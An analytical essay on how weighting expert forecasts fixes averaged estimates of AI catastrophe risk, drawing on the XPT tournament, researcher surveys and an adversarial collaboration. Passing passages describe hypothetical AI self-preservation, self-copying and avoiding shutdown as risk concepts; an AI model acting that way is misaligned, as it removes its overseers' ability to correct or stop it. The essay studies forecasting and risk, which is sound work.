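# Choosing Which Experts to Trust on AI Catastrophe Without Assuming the Answer

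## How the choice of weights fixes an averaged estimate of AI risk

AI has never caused a catastrophe, so there is no past frequency from which to calculate the probability that it will cause one this century, and anyone who wants a number has to rely on people's judgment. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists published estimates of the probability of extinction or a comparable disaster from AI by 2120 that range from 0.0005% to 10%. Funders, governments and researchers who need a single figure usually combine several estimates, most often by averaging. Whoever combines them, the aggregator, has to decide whose estimates to include and how much weight to give each one.

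The choice of weights can settle the result. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) asked whether speeding up science does more good than harm, given that new biology may let terrorists engineer deadly viruses. Clancy took the risk figures from a tournament in which two groups had answered the same questions. The subject specialists' answers implied an annual extinction risk 143 times as high as the generalist forecasters' answers did. On the specialists' figure, faster science is expected to do more harm than good if one values the long-run future at more than roughly 100 to 500 years of present-day welfare. On the generalists' figure, that threshold is 20,000 to 100,000 years. Clancy put about a 3 in 4 chance on the generalists being right and, partly for that reason, favored faster science. A reader who used the same model but trusted the specialists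 could easily oppose it.

The same tournament asked about AI, where the same choice arises. A weight is the share of influence that one person's estimate has on the combined figure, so leaving someone out gives them a weight of zero. "Expert" is used loosely in this debate for two kinds of people. Domain experts are trusted for their knowledge of the subject, and superforecasters for their unusually accurate records in past tournaments on short-run questions, such as who will win a foreign election. Two separate labels describe a person's view of AI risk. A skeptic puts the chance of AI catastrophe this century very low, typically below about 1%, and a concerned researcher puts it high enough to dominate planning, typically at 10% or more.

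### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament, usually called the XPT, from June through October 2022. As Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, describes it, the aim was to get careful forecasts of the risks facing humanity over the next century from 169 people. They comprised 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts, 32 of whom specialized in AI. (Some of the institute's posts print the first two counts the wrong way round.)

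Participants forecast in four stages. They first worked alone, then revised their forecasts in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. Next, the organizers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams and let them argue. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and reasoning and could revise again. Teammates voted on whose explanations had helped most, and the winners got cash. On questions that nobody could check for decades, the organizers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast.

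By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. (Extinction here includes a fall in world population to below 5,000.) For an AI catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. These forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what either group would say now. They are still a clear example of disagreement, because both groups had serious credentials, used the same definitions and were in contact for months, yet their medians for extinction differed by a factor of about eight.

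Contact between the two groups did little to close the gap. Over the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially moved the other's views. Because the groups still disagree, an averaged estimate depends on how much weight each one gets.

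### What the weights do

Suppose an aggregator treats each group's median as one estimate and takes a weighted average. With equal weights, the extinction figure is 0.5 × 0.38% + 0.5 × 3% = 1.69%. Other weights give other figures:

| Weighting | AI extinction by 2100 | AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-tenths to superforecasters | 0.64% | 3.12% |
| By number of people who answered | 1.03% | 4.64% |
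| Equal weight to each group | 1.69% | 7.07% |
| Nine-tenths to AI experts | 2.74% | 11.01% |

Every row uses the same estimates, yet the extinction figure varies more than fourfold. Counting every participant equally, as in the second row, gives the superforecasters three-quarters of the influence, because 88 of them answered the extinction question, compared with 29 AI experts. The recruiters set those weights when they sent out invitations, even though equal counting seems to involve no choice. Taking the median of the whole pool instead of the mean doesn't avoid this, because the median also depends on who is in the pool.

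There is an exact statement of what is going on. Write w for a weight, p for an estimate, and take all averages over the people in the pool. The weighted mean is the average of w × p divided by the average of w. The covariance of w and p, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is by definition the average of w × p minus the average of w times the average of p. Divide that through by the average of w, rearrange, and the result is

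weighted mean = simple mean + Cov(weight, estimate) / mean weight.

Suppose the superforecasters in the XPT get a weight of 0.9 and the AI experts get 0.1. The mean weight is 0.5, and the simple mean of the two estimates is 1.69%. Each weight is 0.4 from its mean and each estimate is 1.31 points from its mean, in opposite directions, so the covariance is −0.4 × 1.31 = −0.524. Dividing this by the mean weight gives a correction of −1.048 points, so the weighted average is 1.69 − 1.048 = 0.642, which is the 0.64% in the table. Swapping the weights reverses the sign of the correction and gives 1.69 + 1.048 = 2.738%.

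Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives a more general version for surveys, where people with certain opinions may be more likely to respond. Meng's form splits the correction into three factors: the correlation between weights and estimates, the spread of the weights relative to their mean, and the spread of the estimates. If any of them is zero, weighting doesn't change the average. For example, if two people estimate 0.38% and two estimate 3%, doubling the weight of one person in each pair makes the weights unequal but leaves the average at 1.69%. Weights change the average only to the extent that they vary with opinions, so any weighting rule that changes it gives more weight to people on one side.

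No choice of weights can take the average outside the range of the estimates. In an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, objects to the assumption that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates, because both may be too high or both too low.

### Why nobody can score the answer in time

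In weather forecasting, an aggregator can wait to see who was right and give more weight to the people with better scores. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is an unresolvable question, meaning that the answer will not be known in time to score the people who answered it. If AI causes extinction, few or no people will remain to score the forecasts. If it kills a tenth of humanity, the survivors could score them, but too late for the decisions the forecasts were meant to inform. If no catastrophe happens, that will not be known until 2100.

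Even then, a "no" would be weak evidence about which group's forecast was better. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would not cause extinction by 2100 was 99.62%, and the AI experts' was 97%. Someone who had thought the two figures equally credible, and then learned that humanity had survived, should put about 50.7% on the superforecasters' figure and 49.3% on the AI experts'. A "yes" would favor the AI experts' figure by nearly eight to one, but nobody would be left to use that evidence. Karger says in the interview that if an event is so rare that it almost certainly won't happen, the person who said 1% and the person who said one in a million will probably never find out which of them was right.

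The obvious response is to score experts on other questions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), written before the tournament, describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Questions about next year's events have clear answers, but their bearing on long-run risk is debatable, and the questions that plainly bear on it take decades to resolve. An aggregator can weight experts' long-run forecasts by their accuracy on short-run questions, but someone has to judge whether that accuracy carries over, and no score is available for that judgment.

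### The circle

The weight on a person's estimate should depend on how reliable that person is on this question. With no scores to go by, the aggregator has to judge reliability from the quality of the person's arguments, what the person knows or has overlooked, and possible motives for error. But how good an argument for catastrophe looks depends a good deal on whether one already finds catastrophe plausible. An aggregator who thinks the risk is negligible will see an estimate of 10% as a mistake and attribute it to the researcher's enthusiasm or social circle, while one who thinks the risk is 10% will attribute an estimate of 0.1% to not having studied the subject. Either way, the weights vary with the estimates, and by the identity above, the average that the aggregator publishes as expert opinion moves toward the aggregator's own starting opinion.

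Weighting experts by how closely they agree with the aggregator can simply reproduce the aggregator's own estimate. For example, an aggregator might privately believe that the chance of extinction is 0.5% and weight each XPT group in inverse proportion to its distance from that belief. The superforecasters' median is 0.12 percentage points away and the AI experts' is 2.5 points away, so the weights are about 0.954 and 0.046, and the weighted average is 0.5%. An aggregator who starts at 2.5% and follows the same rule gets 2.5%. With two estimates, this rule always produces the aggregator's starting number if that number lies between them. Real aggregators don't use a rule this crude, and a weaker pull toward one's own view would have a weaker effect. But both of these aggregators could say that a weighted panel of experts agrees with them, and if either became more confident as a result, they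 would be counting their own opinion twice.

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger on a podcast, had expected to trust the superforecasters because they had a record of making good numerical forecasts. But their estimates for some of the risks were lower than Rodriguez's own, which made it tempting to shift weight back to the domain experts. Rodriguez called this "strange and yucky and weird" and was suspicious of it. I suspect most aggregators who have felt the same temptation have not said so publicly.

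The shift may be rational. Someone with strong independent evidence that the risk is high has some reason to trust people who deny it less, just as a chemist may trust someone less for getting a known boiling point wrong. But readers consult an average of experts to learn something beyond the aggregator's own opinion, and the average can't provide that to the extent that the aggregator's opinion set the weights.

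### What a neutral criterion would have to be

The natural way to avoid assuming the answer when choosing experts is to use a neutral criterion, but only one of the several meanings of "neutral" addresses this circularity.

A criterion is neutral in wording if it doesn't mention anyone's opinion about AI. "Count people with a good forecasting record" and "count people who have published on AI" are both neutral in this sense. This kind of neutrality is easy to achieve but offers little protection, because an aggregator who wants a low figure can keep trying neutrally worded rules until one produces it.

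A criterion may also be neutral in effect, meaning that the weights it produces do not correlate with the estimates. The covariance is then zero too, so the weighted mean equals the simple mean. Requiring neutrality in effect therefore means requiring that weighting never change the answer. Accuracy on the first XPT questions to resolve was nearly neutral in this sense. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports correlations near zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, so weights based on that accuracy would have shifted the average little.

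A criterion for choosing experts avoids circularity if people can accept the reasons for thinking it picks out reliable experts without first deciding whether the risk is high or low. Such a criterion is view-neutral, and it may heavily favor one side without being unfair to the other. Suppose skeptics and concerned researchers agree in advance to discount anyone who misread the question, for instance by taking "extinction" to include the collapse of governments. They then find that most of the people who misread it gave high estimates. Discounting those estimates lowers the average, but the concerned researchers have no grounds for complaint, because misreading a question is a defect whatever the true risk is. The same rule would have raised the average if most of those people had given low estimates.

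The criteria people propose are harder to classify. In the interview, Karger gives the usual case for each group. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, so perhaps their views should count for more. But if AI is changing the world so fast that only people at the frontier understand it, a record built in ordinary times may not carry over, and the domain experts' views should count for more. Both rules are worded neutrally, but their justifications depend on whether AI is a break with the past, which is a large part of what skeptics and concerned researchers disagree about.

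The speed of AI progress is only part of the disagreement about AI risk. In the XPT, the superforecasters expected advanced AI by 2060 and the domain experts by 2046, a much smaller disagreement than the one about extinction. A person can believe that AI is moving too fast for generalists to follow and still think that it will probably not kill anyone. Justifying a weighting by frontier knowledge therefore means taking a position on one disputed premise, while the probability of catastrophe also depends on several others.

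## The case that skeptics are uninformed

One reason to give a low estimate little weight is that the person who made it never studied the arguments for a high one. Many concerned researchers think this is true of most skeptics. They argue that the case for catastrophe has several steps, which people don't learn by training image classifiers or forecasting elections. On this view, someone who hasn't worked through those steps has little to go on except that nothing like this has happened before, and so gives a very low estimate.

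Suppose two people put the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.5%. One spent months on the arguments and found a flaw. The other has never heard the arguments and is relying only on the fact that human extinction has no precedent. Someone combining the estimates learns something from the first but nothing from the second, since everyone already knew that humanity has survived so far. A hundred estimates of the second kind would add no more than one does, because they all rest on the same fact, yet a simple average gives each one full weight.

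The blogger Scott Alexander raised this objection to the XPT in July 2023, soon after the results came out. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* quotes his view that many participants "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before." Alexander suspected that even some of the "AI experts" might be people who build robot arms. He thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, probably wasn't enough for even a smart person to absorb the subject.

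Peter McCluskey, who took part in the tournament, thought the concerned side was also badly prepared. He had mostly forgotten that smart people still saw recent AI advances as hype, and was "unprepared to explain why I thought AI was underhyped in 2022." If Alexander and McCluskey are right, many superforecasters may never have heard a good version of the arguments, so the fact that they didn't change their forecasts during the XPT is weak evidence against those arguments. Alexander's objection counts against the AI experts' 3% as well as the superforecasters' 0.38%.

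### What AI experts know about AI safety

Field (2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*) tried to measure how much AI experts know about the arguments. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 PhD students, 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers at the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. That fellowship supplied most of the safety researchers in the sample.

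Respondents rated their familiarity with eight concepts, from "never heard of it" to "know it well." Four came from reviews of the AI safety literature:

- the AI alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values
- scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors
- instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on
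- coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should aim at what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed

The other four came from machine-learning courses at Stanford. Field counted people as unfamiliar with a concept if they had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

| Concept | Subject | Unfamiliar, all respondents | Unfamiliar, academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI safety | 77% | 80% |
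| Instrumental convergence | AI safety | 63% | 70% |
| Scalable oversight | AI safety | 58% | 63% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Machine learning | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 41% | 44% |
| AI alignment problem | AI safety | 33% | 30% |
| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 2% | 0% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Machine learning | 0% | 0% |

According to the abstract, only 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure counts only those who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it. Still, most of these experts could not have explained the concept, which is a central step in many arguments that AI could become dangerous without anyone intending it.

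Field also asked respondents how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only seven safety researchers seem to have answered, since their averages on all nine statements in the survey are multiples of one-seventh.

Across the whole sample, people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated. Field concludes that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Much of that correlation could come from the safety researchers alone. If they were 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with the term than everyone else, which is a plausible guess, their scores on the risk question would create a correlation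 of roughly −0.17 even with no relationship between familiarity and concern among the other respondents.

People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Although 63% of respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is much of what the term describes. And 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many people who don't know the terms still don't dismiss the danger.

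A skeptic can reply that the people worried about AI catastrophe are the uninformed ones. The safety researchers in Field's sample knew somewhat less than the others about some machine-learning concepts, especially advanced ones such as Markov random fields, a way of modeling many linked variables. Perhaps people find stories about power-seeking machines convincing because they don't know enough about how real machines work. Many AI researchers seem to believe something like this. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 671 of them to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research. About 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent."

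Weighting people by their knowledge of safety concepts will tend to raise the average risk estimate, while weighting them by their knowledge of machine learning may well lower it. An aggregator can defend either choice by saying that ignorance is a defect whatever the true risk is, but ignorance of a body of writing is a defect only if the writing is worth knowing. Astrologers would beat most of their critics on a test of astrological vocabulary, but nobody thinks they should therefore get more weight on whether astrology works. A skeptic who regards the safety literature as speculation will feel the same way about knowledge of terms like coherent extrapolated volition. Concerned researchers can answer that some of the most distinguished scientists in AI, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, take the danger seriously, and that no comparable group of astronomers defends astrology.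 That is a good reason to read the arguments before rejecting them, but it doesn't show that anyone who reads them will be persuaded.

### Why familiarity and concern go together

In a much larger survey in October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 published AI researchers about the future of AI and how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9% for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little. But on a separate question about how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be, both groups gave a median of 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

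The 5% median among people who had hardly thought about the subject counts against the charge that skeptics are uninformed. These respondents chose one of two options, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* glosses as "I can't remember thinking about this" and "It has come up in conversation a few times." If low estimates mostly came from not knowing the arguments, this group should have given low estimates. But their median matched the whole sample's and was about thirteen times the superforecasters' 0.38% in the XPT. (The questions differ, since the researchers were also counting severe disempowerment and mostly had no deadline of 2100.) So discounting the uninformed would not change this survey's result very much. Keeping only the people who had thought most about the issue would raise the median from 5% to 9%.

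Even that difference has two possible explanations. People who study the subject may discover a real danger, or people who are already worried may choose to study it. A survey can't show which is right, because both could produce the same results. Suppose 400 of 1,000 researchers have studied the arguments, and three-quarters of those 400 are worried, compared with only a third of the other 600.

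This could happen because studying the subject changes people's minds. Suppose a third of 1,000 researchers start out worried, and 400 chosen at random study the subject. By the end, 300 of those 400 are worried, compared with 200 of the 600 who didn't study it.

Now suppose that studying the arguments changes nobody's mind. Half the researchers start out worried because of their temperament or the company they keep. Of these 500, 60% go on to study the arguments, compared with 20% of the 500 who are not worried. So 300 worried and 100 unworried researchers have studied the arguments, and 200 worried and 400 unworried researchers have not. These are the same numbers as in the first story, but here an aggregator who gives extra weight to the well-read is only giving extra weight to the worried.

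Grace and colleagues say that thinking about a topic presumably improves predictions about it, but that people may also think a lot about AI risk because they are concerned. There is evidence that worried people do seek the subject out. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk gave an average estimate of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment before anyone had spoken. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Differences in wording and more than two years of AI progress may explain part of that gap, but self-selection probably explains a good deal of it. Many people who join the AI safety field are also convinced of the risk before they join.

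To separate the two explanations, something other than people's own interest has to decide who studies. Field did this on a small scale by randomly giving each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the *WIRED* article. This is little evidence for or against the charge that skeptics are uninformed, because five minutes of reading isn't enough to understand the subject.

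### Eighty hours of argument

A better test would be to teach people with low estimates the arguments at length and see whether their estimates rise. The Forecasting Research Institute came close to this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven skeptics from the XPT, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. The organizers matched them with eleven concerned participants, AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, whom they expected to give estimates above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended the first of these concerned participants. Others came from the wider effective altruism community, which has long treated AI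 risk as a priority.

The design addressed most of the complaints about the XPT. Participants spent eight weeks on a single subject. The skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff suggested. Most of them also attended question sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarize the other's views. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31.

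The skeptics hardly changed their estimates. Their median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. (The organizers counted both extinction and a collapse so deep that humanity fails to recover for a million years.) Five skeptics raised their estimates because of something they had learned or reconsidered, and four lowered theirs. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, so nearly all of the small convergence came from the group that this argument assumes is better informed.

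The skeptics' arguments may explain only part of that fall. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to events outside the project. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than these participants had expected.

By the end, the skeptics could say what the other side believed. When asked for the best arguments for concern, they named the speed of recent progress, the technical difficulty of alignment, the commercial pressure to be careless, and instrumental convergence, all of which the concerned participants had also given. The concerned participants were about as good at describing the skeptics' case. They said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for catastrophe are mostly theoretical.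 The organizers compared the lists themselves, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. But someone who can name instrumental convergence as one of an opponent's best arguments is much better informed than most of the experts in Field's survey.

### What the two sides disagreed about

To find out what other than ignorance might explain the groups' disagreement, the organizers looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-run risk. Participants and staff suggested about 250 questions, most of which would resolve by 2030, and the participants forecast the most promising ones. For each, they estimated how likely the event was and what probability they would give to existential catastrophe if it happened.

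One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median skeptic said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, but put the chance of it at only 1%. The median concerned participant put that chance at 25%. The organizers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

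Anyone with a very low estimate must expect most news to leave it low, so that small figure isn't a sign of stubbornness. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't consistently assign more than a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or above, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

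The most informative question for each group, among those resolving by 2030, was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030. For the concerned participants, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimates had halved. If the researchers did say this, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median skeptic's wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason for the overall pattern is that people expect colleagues whose judgment they trust to change their minds only on good evidence. Whatever the reason, both groups were already weighting experts, as an aggregator does. They gave most weight to experts who resembled them, and the skeptics gave alignment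 researchers almost no weight on this question.

The two groups agreed on a good deal. The median skeptic saw a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant saw an 88% chance. The skeptics put the chance that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being, at 30%, and the concerned participants put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

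This disagreement reflected different habits of reasoning. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the extinction of large mammals on most continents. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the skeptics generally wanted to see AI systems do something dangerous first. Because the two groups disagreed about how far to trust such arguments, reading more of them is unlikely to settle the matter.

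### How much of the charge survives

The collaboration is strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that skeptics would change their minds if they considered the arguments carefully. These skeptics spent about two working weeks discussing the arguments with some of the people best placed to explain them. An aggregator can't reasonably discard their 0.12% estimate on the grounds that they were unfamiliar with the arguments.

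But there were only eleven skeptics, and the organizers chose people who had already been through the XPT and still put the risk of extinction below 1%. Anyone easily persuaded by the arguments would probably have had a higher estimate before recruitment began. The study is therefore weak evidence of what 80 hours would do to a typical machine-learning researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence, and Alexander may still be right about many of the other people in the XPT. The study also had no comparison group of skeptics who spent the same eight weeks on something else, so the arguments might have raised estimates slightly while the news about AI policy lowered them.

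The funder's staff knew the field and could pick concerned participants who would argue the case well, so their failure to persuade the skeptics is more informative than a random group's would have been. But the staff and the effective altruism community supplied both the advocates and much of the reading. A skeptic unmoved by that community's version of the argument might respond to another, such as one from an engineer who had come to worry about AI while building it.

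Concerned researchers can also reply that the skeptics learned to recite the arguments without grasping them. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper level of understanding than being able to summarize a view, and that it may take longer to reach. This is quite possible, since students can often state a theorem well before they see why it is true. But an aggregator who wants to weight people by deeper understanding needs a way to recognize it without looking at their estimates. An aggregator who accepts only a higher estimate as evidence that a skeptic has understood is weighting people by agreement. To avoid this, the aggregator could set a standard before seeing anyone's estimate, such as a certain number of hours and a summary that the other side accepts as fair, and hold both sides to it. The aggregator would then have to give full weight to everyone who meets the standard,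 including people who still estimate 0.12%.

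## The case that concerned researchers are biased

Skeptics have another explanation for why the people who know the AI safety literature best are also the most worried. They say hardly anyone takes up AI safety without already believing that the danger is large. Once there, researchers work among people who agree with them, earn respect by contributing to a shared cause, and draw salaries from donors who think the problem is urgent. A researcher who decided after five years that the risk was only 0.1% would have to tell friends and funders that the work was probably unnecessary. This can distort estimates without anyone lying, if people look harder for flaws in unwelcome arguments than in welcome ones.

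This charge combines a claim about who joins the field with a claim about what happens to their beliefs afterward. Even if only the first is true, the field's opinion could be a poor guide.

### How selection can produce a majority

Suppose 1,000 AI researchers hear the argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and 10% of them find it convincing. Half of those 100 go to work on AI safety. So do 2% of the 900 who were unconvinced, perhaps because the technical problems interest them. The field then has 50 convinced members and 18 unconvinced ones, so about 74% are convinced. The calculation gives the same result whether or not the argument is sound, as long as 10% of researchers find it convincing.

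The size of this selection effect is easiest to see in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. The odds that a member of the field is convinced are the odds for researchers in general, multiplied by how many times as likely convinced researchers are to join as unconvinced ones. Here the general odds are 1 to 9 and convinced researchers are 25 times as likely to join, so the odds inside the field are 25 to 9.

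The field's opinion still depends partly on how persuasive the argument is. If the argument had convinced 20% of researchers, 86% of the field would be convinced, and if it had convinced 5%, 57% would be. But an outsider who sees only the field and doesn't know the joining rates can't work out the original 10%.

Departures can add to the effect. If 10% of the unconvinced members leave each year, compared with 2% of the convinced ones, the field will be about 81% convinced after five years, even if nobody joins or changes their mind.

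### Who took part in the tournament

Critics often point to the XPT experts' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. According to the 2023 report on the tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This isn't surprising, because the organizers recruited experts partly by contacting organizations that work on existential risk and by advertising on blogs and Twitter.

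The figures are weaker evidence than they look. They cover all 80 experts, including specialists in nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, so they don't show how many of the 32 AI experts had such ties. Going to one meetup is also only a slight connection, and some people may have gone because they were already worried about AI.

According to the same report, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. A skeptic can read this as a measure of commitment to a cause and a concerned researcher as a measure of experience, because the figures fit both readings equally well.

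Worried people also seem more willing to volunteer for forecasting exercises. When the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025, about half the questions were about benchmarks related to automating AI research, and others were about dangers such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and humans losing control of AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the respondents as mostly junior people who expected advanced AI fairly soon and saw a high risk of catastrophe.

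If the AI safety community were the main cause of high estimates, the gap between experts and superforecasters should be unusually wide for AI. The gap was unusually wide in percentage points, but as a ratio it was similar to the gap for nuclear war. Nuclear experts in the XPT put the chance of human extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For AI, the ratio was eight. People who choose to study a danger may tend to overrate it, or superforecasters may give numbers that are too low for every kind of extinction. Either would explain much of the AI gap without any bias specific to AI safety, although some of the nuclear experts may also have had ties to effective altruism.

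Concern about serious harm has also spread well beyond one community. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarizes a survey from May and June 2026 in which both experts and superforecasters thought it more likely than not that AI would drive a major harmful event by 2050. Such an event could fall far short of extinction, so a superforecaster could expect one and still think the AI safety field's estimates of extinction risk are much too high.

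### Extreme forecasts about the distant future

The most direct evidence of bias comes from forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that the XPT participants who were most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. These participants also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

Karger and colleagues' interpretation of these data is that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely as "the risks of embarrassing accuracy feedback" recede. Someone who predicts a dramatic event for 2100 will never have to face the result, whereas predicting one for next year may soon make them look foolish. The researchers offer this partly to explain why months of discussion changed so few minds, and to that extent it also applies to the skeptics, who didn't change their views much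 either.

A well-informed minority could produce the same pattern of forecasts. Two people could agree on every short-range question about AI, and both see a 90% chance that AI will surpass humans at nearly all intellectual work by 2100, but disagree about how dangerous such AI would be. If one thinks it would have a 20% chance of wiping out humanity and the other thinks 0.1%, their forecasts of extinction by 2100 will be about 18% and 0.09%, a ratio of 200. The first person would combine ordinary short-range forecasts with an extreme long-range one whether their fear is groundless or they understand something about controlling superhuman AI that the second has missed.

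A question would help to tell the two apart if it could be checked soon and the worried view made a distinctive prediction about it. In the adversarial collaboration run by Rosenberg and colleagues, participants forecast whether testers would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. The concerned participants thought this far more likely than the skeptics did, so at least some concerned people are willing to make forecasts that could be proved wrong within a decade. However, they were different people from the XPT's most worried participants, and the organizers had looked for questions that would divide concerned participants from skeptics.

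Making moderate forecasts on short-range questions didn't make the experts more accurate, either. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the XPT's forecasts on four AI benchmarks and found that the domain experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had expected faster near-term progress. This finding is about the speed of AI progress and doesn't show whether the experts were right about the danger.

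Worried participants overestimated other people's forecasts, but this doesn't show that their own forecasts were wrong. Most of us assume that others think more as we do than they really do, and this leads to larger errors for people with unusual views. Suppose the median forecast in a group is 1%, and everyone guesses that it lies halfway between the true figure and their own forecast. A person at 0.5% will guess 0.75% and be off by a quarter of a percentage point. A person at 20% will guess 10.5% and be off by 9.5 points. Both have the same bias to the same degree, but the second person's error is larger because their own forecast is further from the median. We would therefore expect a worried minority to make this error whether or not it is right about AI.

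### The case of the philosophers of religion

Philosophers have a similar argument about expert opinion on God. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 67% accepted or leaned toward atheism and about 19% toward theism. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, 69.5% accepted or leaned toward theism. If these specialists are the experts on whether God exists, then most experts favor theism, but their opinion may add little evidence if they entered the field because they already believed in God.

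*Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that the majority view among all philosophers is not an expert verdict on God's existence, because philosophy is so specialized that a leading philosopher of language may never have seriously studied the arguments. It grants that believers are more likely to specialize in those arguments, but adds that some people, including the author, became theists by studying them.

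De Cruz's *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (2018) discusses the worry that philosophy of religion is a disguised defense of what its practitioners already believed. It cites the philosopher Michael Levine, who argues that these philosophers would never accept such poor answers to the problem of evil (why a good God would allow suffering) if they weren't already sure that God exists. A skeptic about AI catastrophe could similarly argue that the safety literature's arguments may look strong only to people who already expect a catastrophe.

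By the rule above, selection could account for the whole difference if theists were about ten times as likely as other philosophers to specialize in religion. That ratio seems plausible, since religious belief is an obvious reason to find the subject interesting. The ratio in the AI example was even larger, with convinced researchers 25 times as likely to join.

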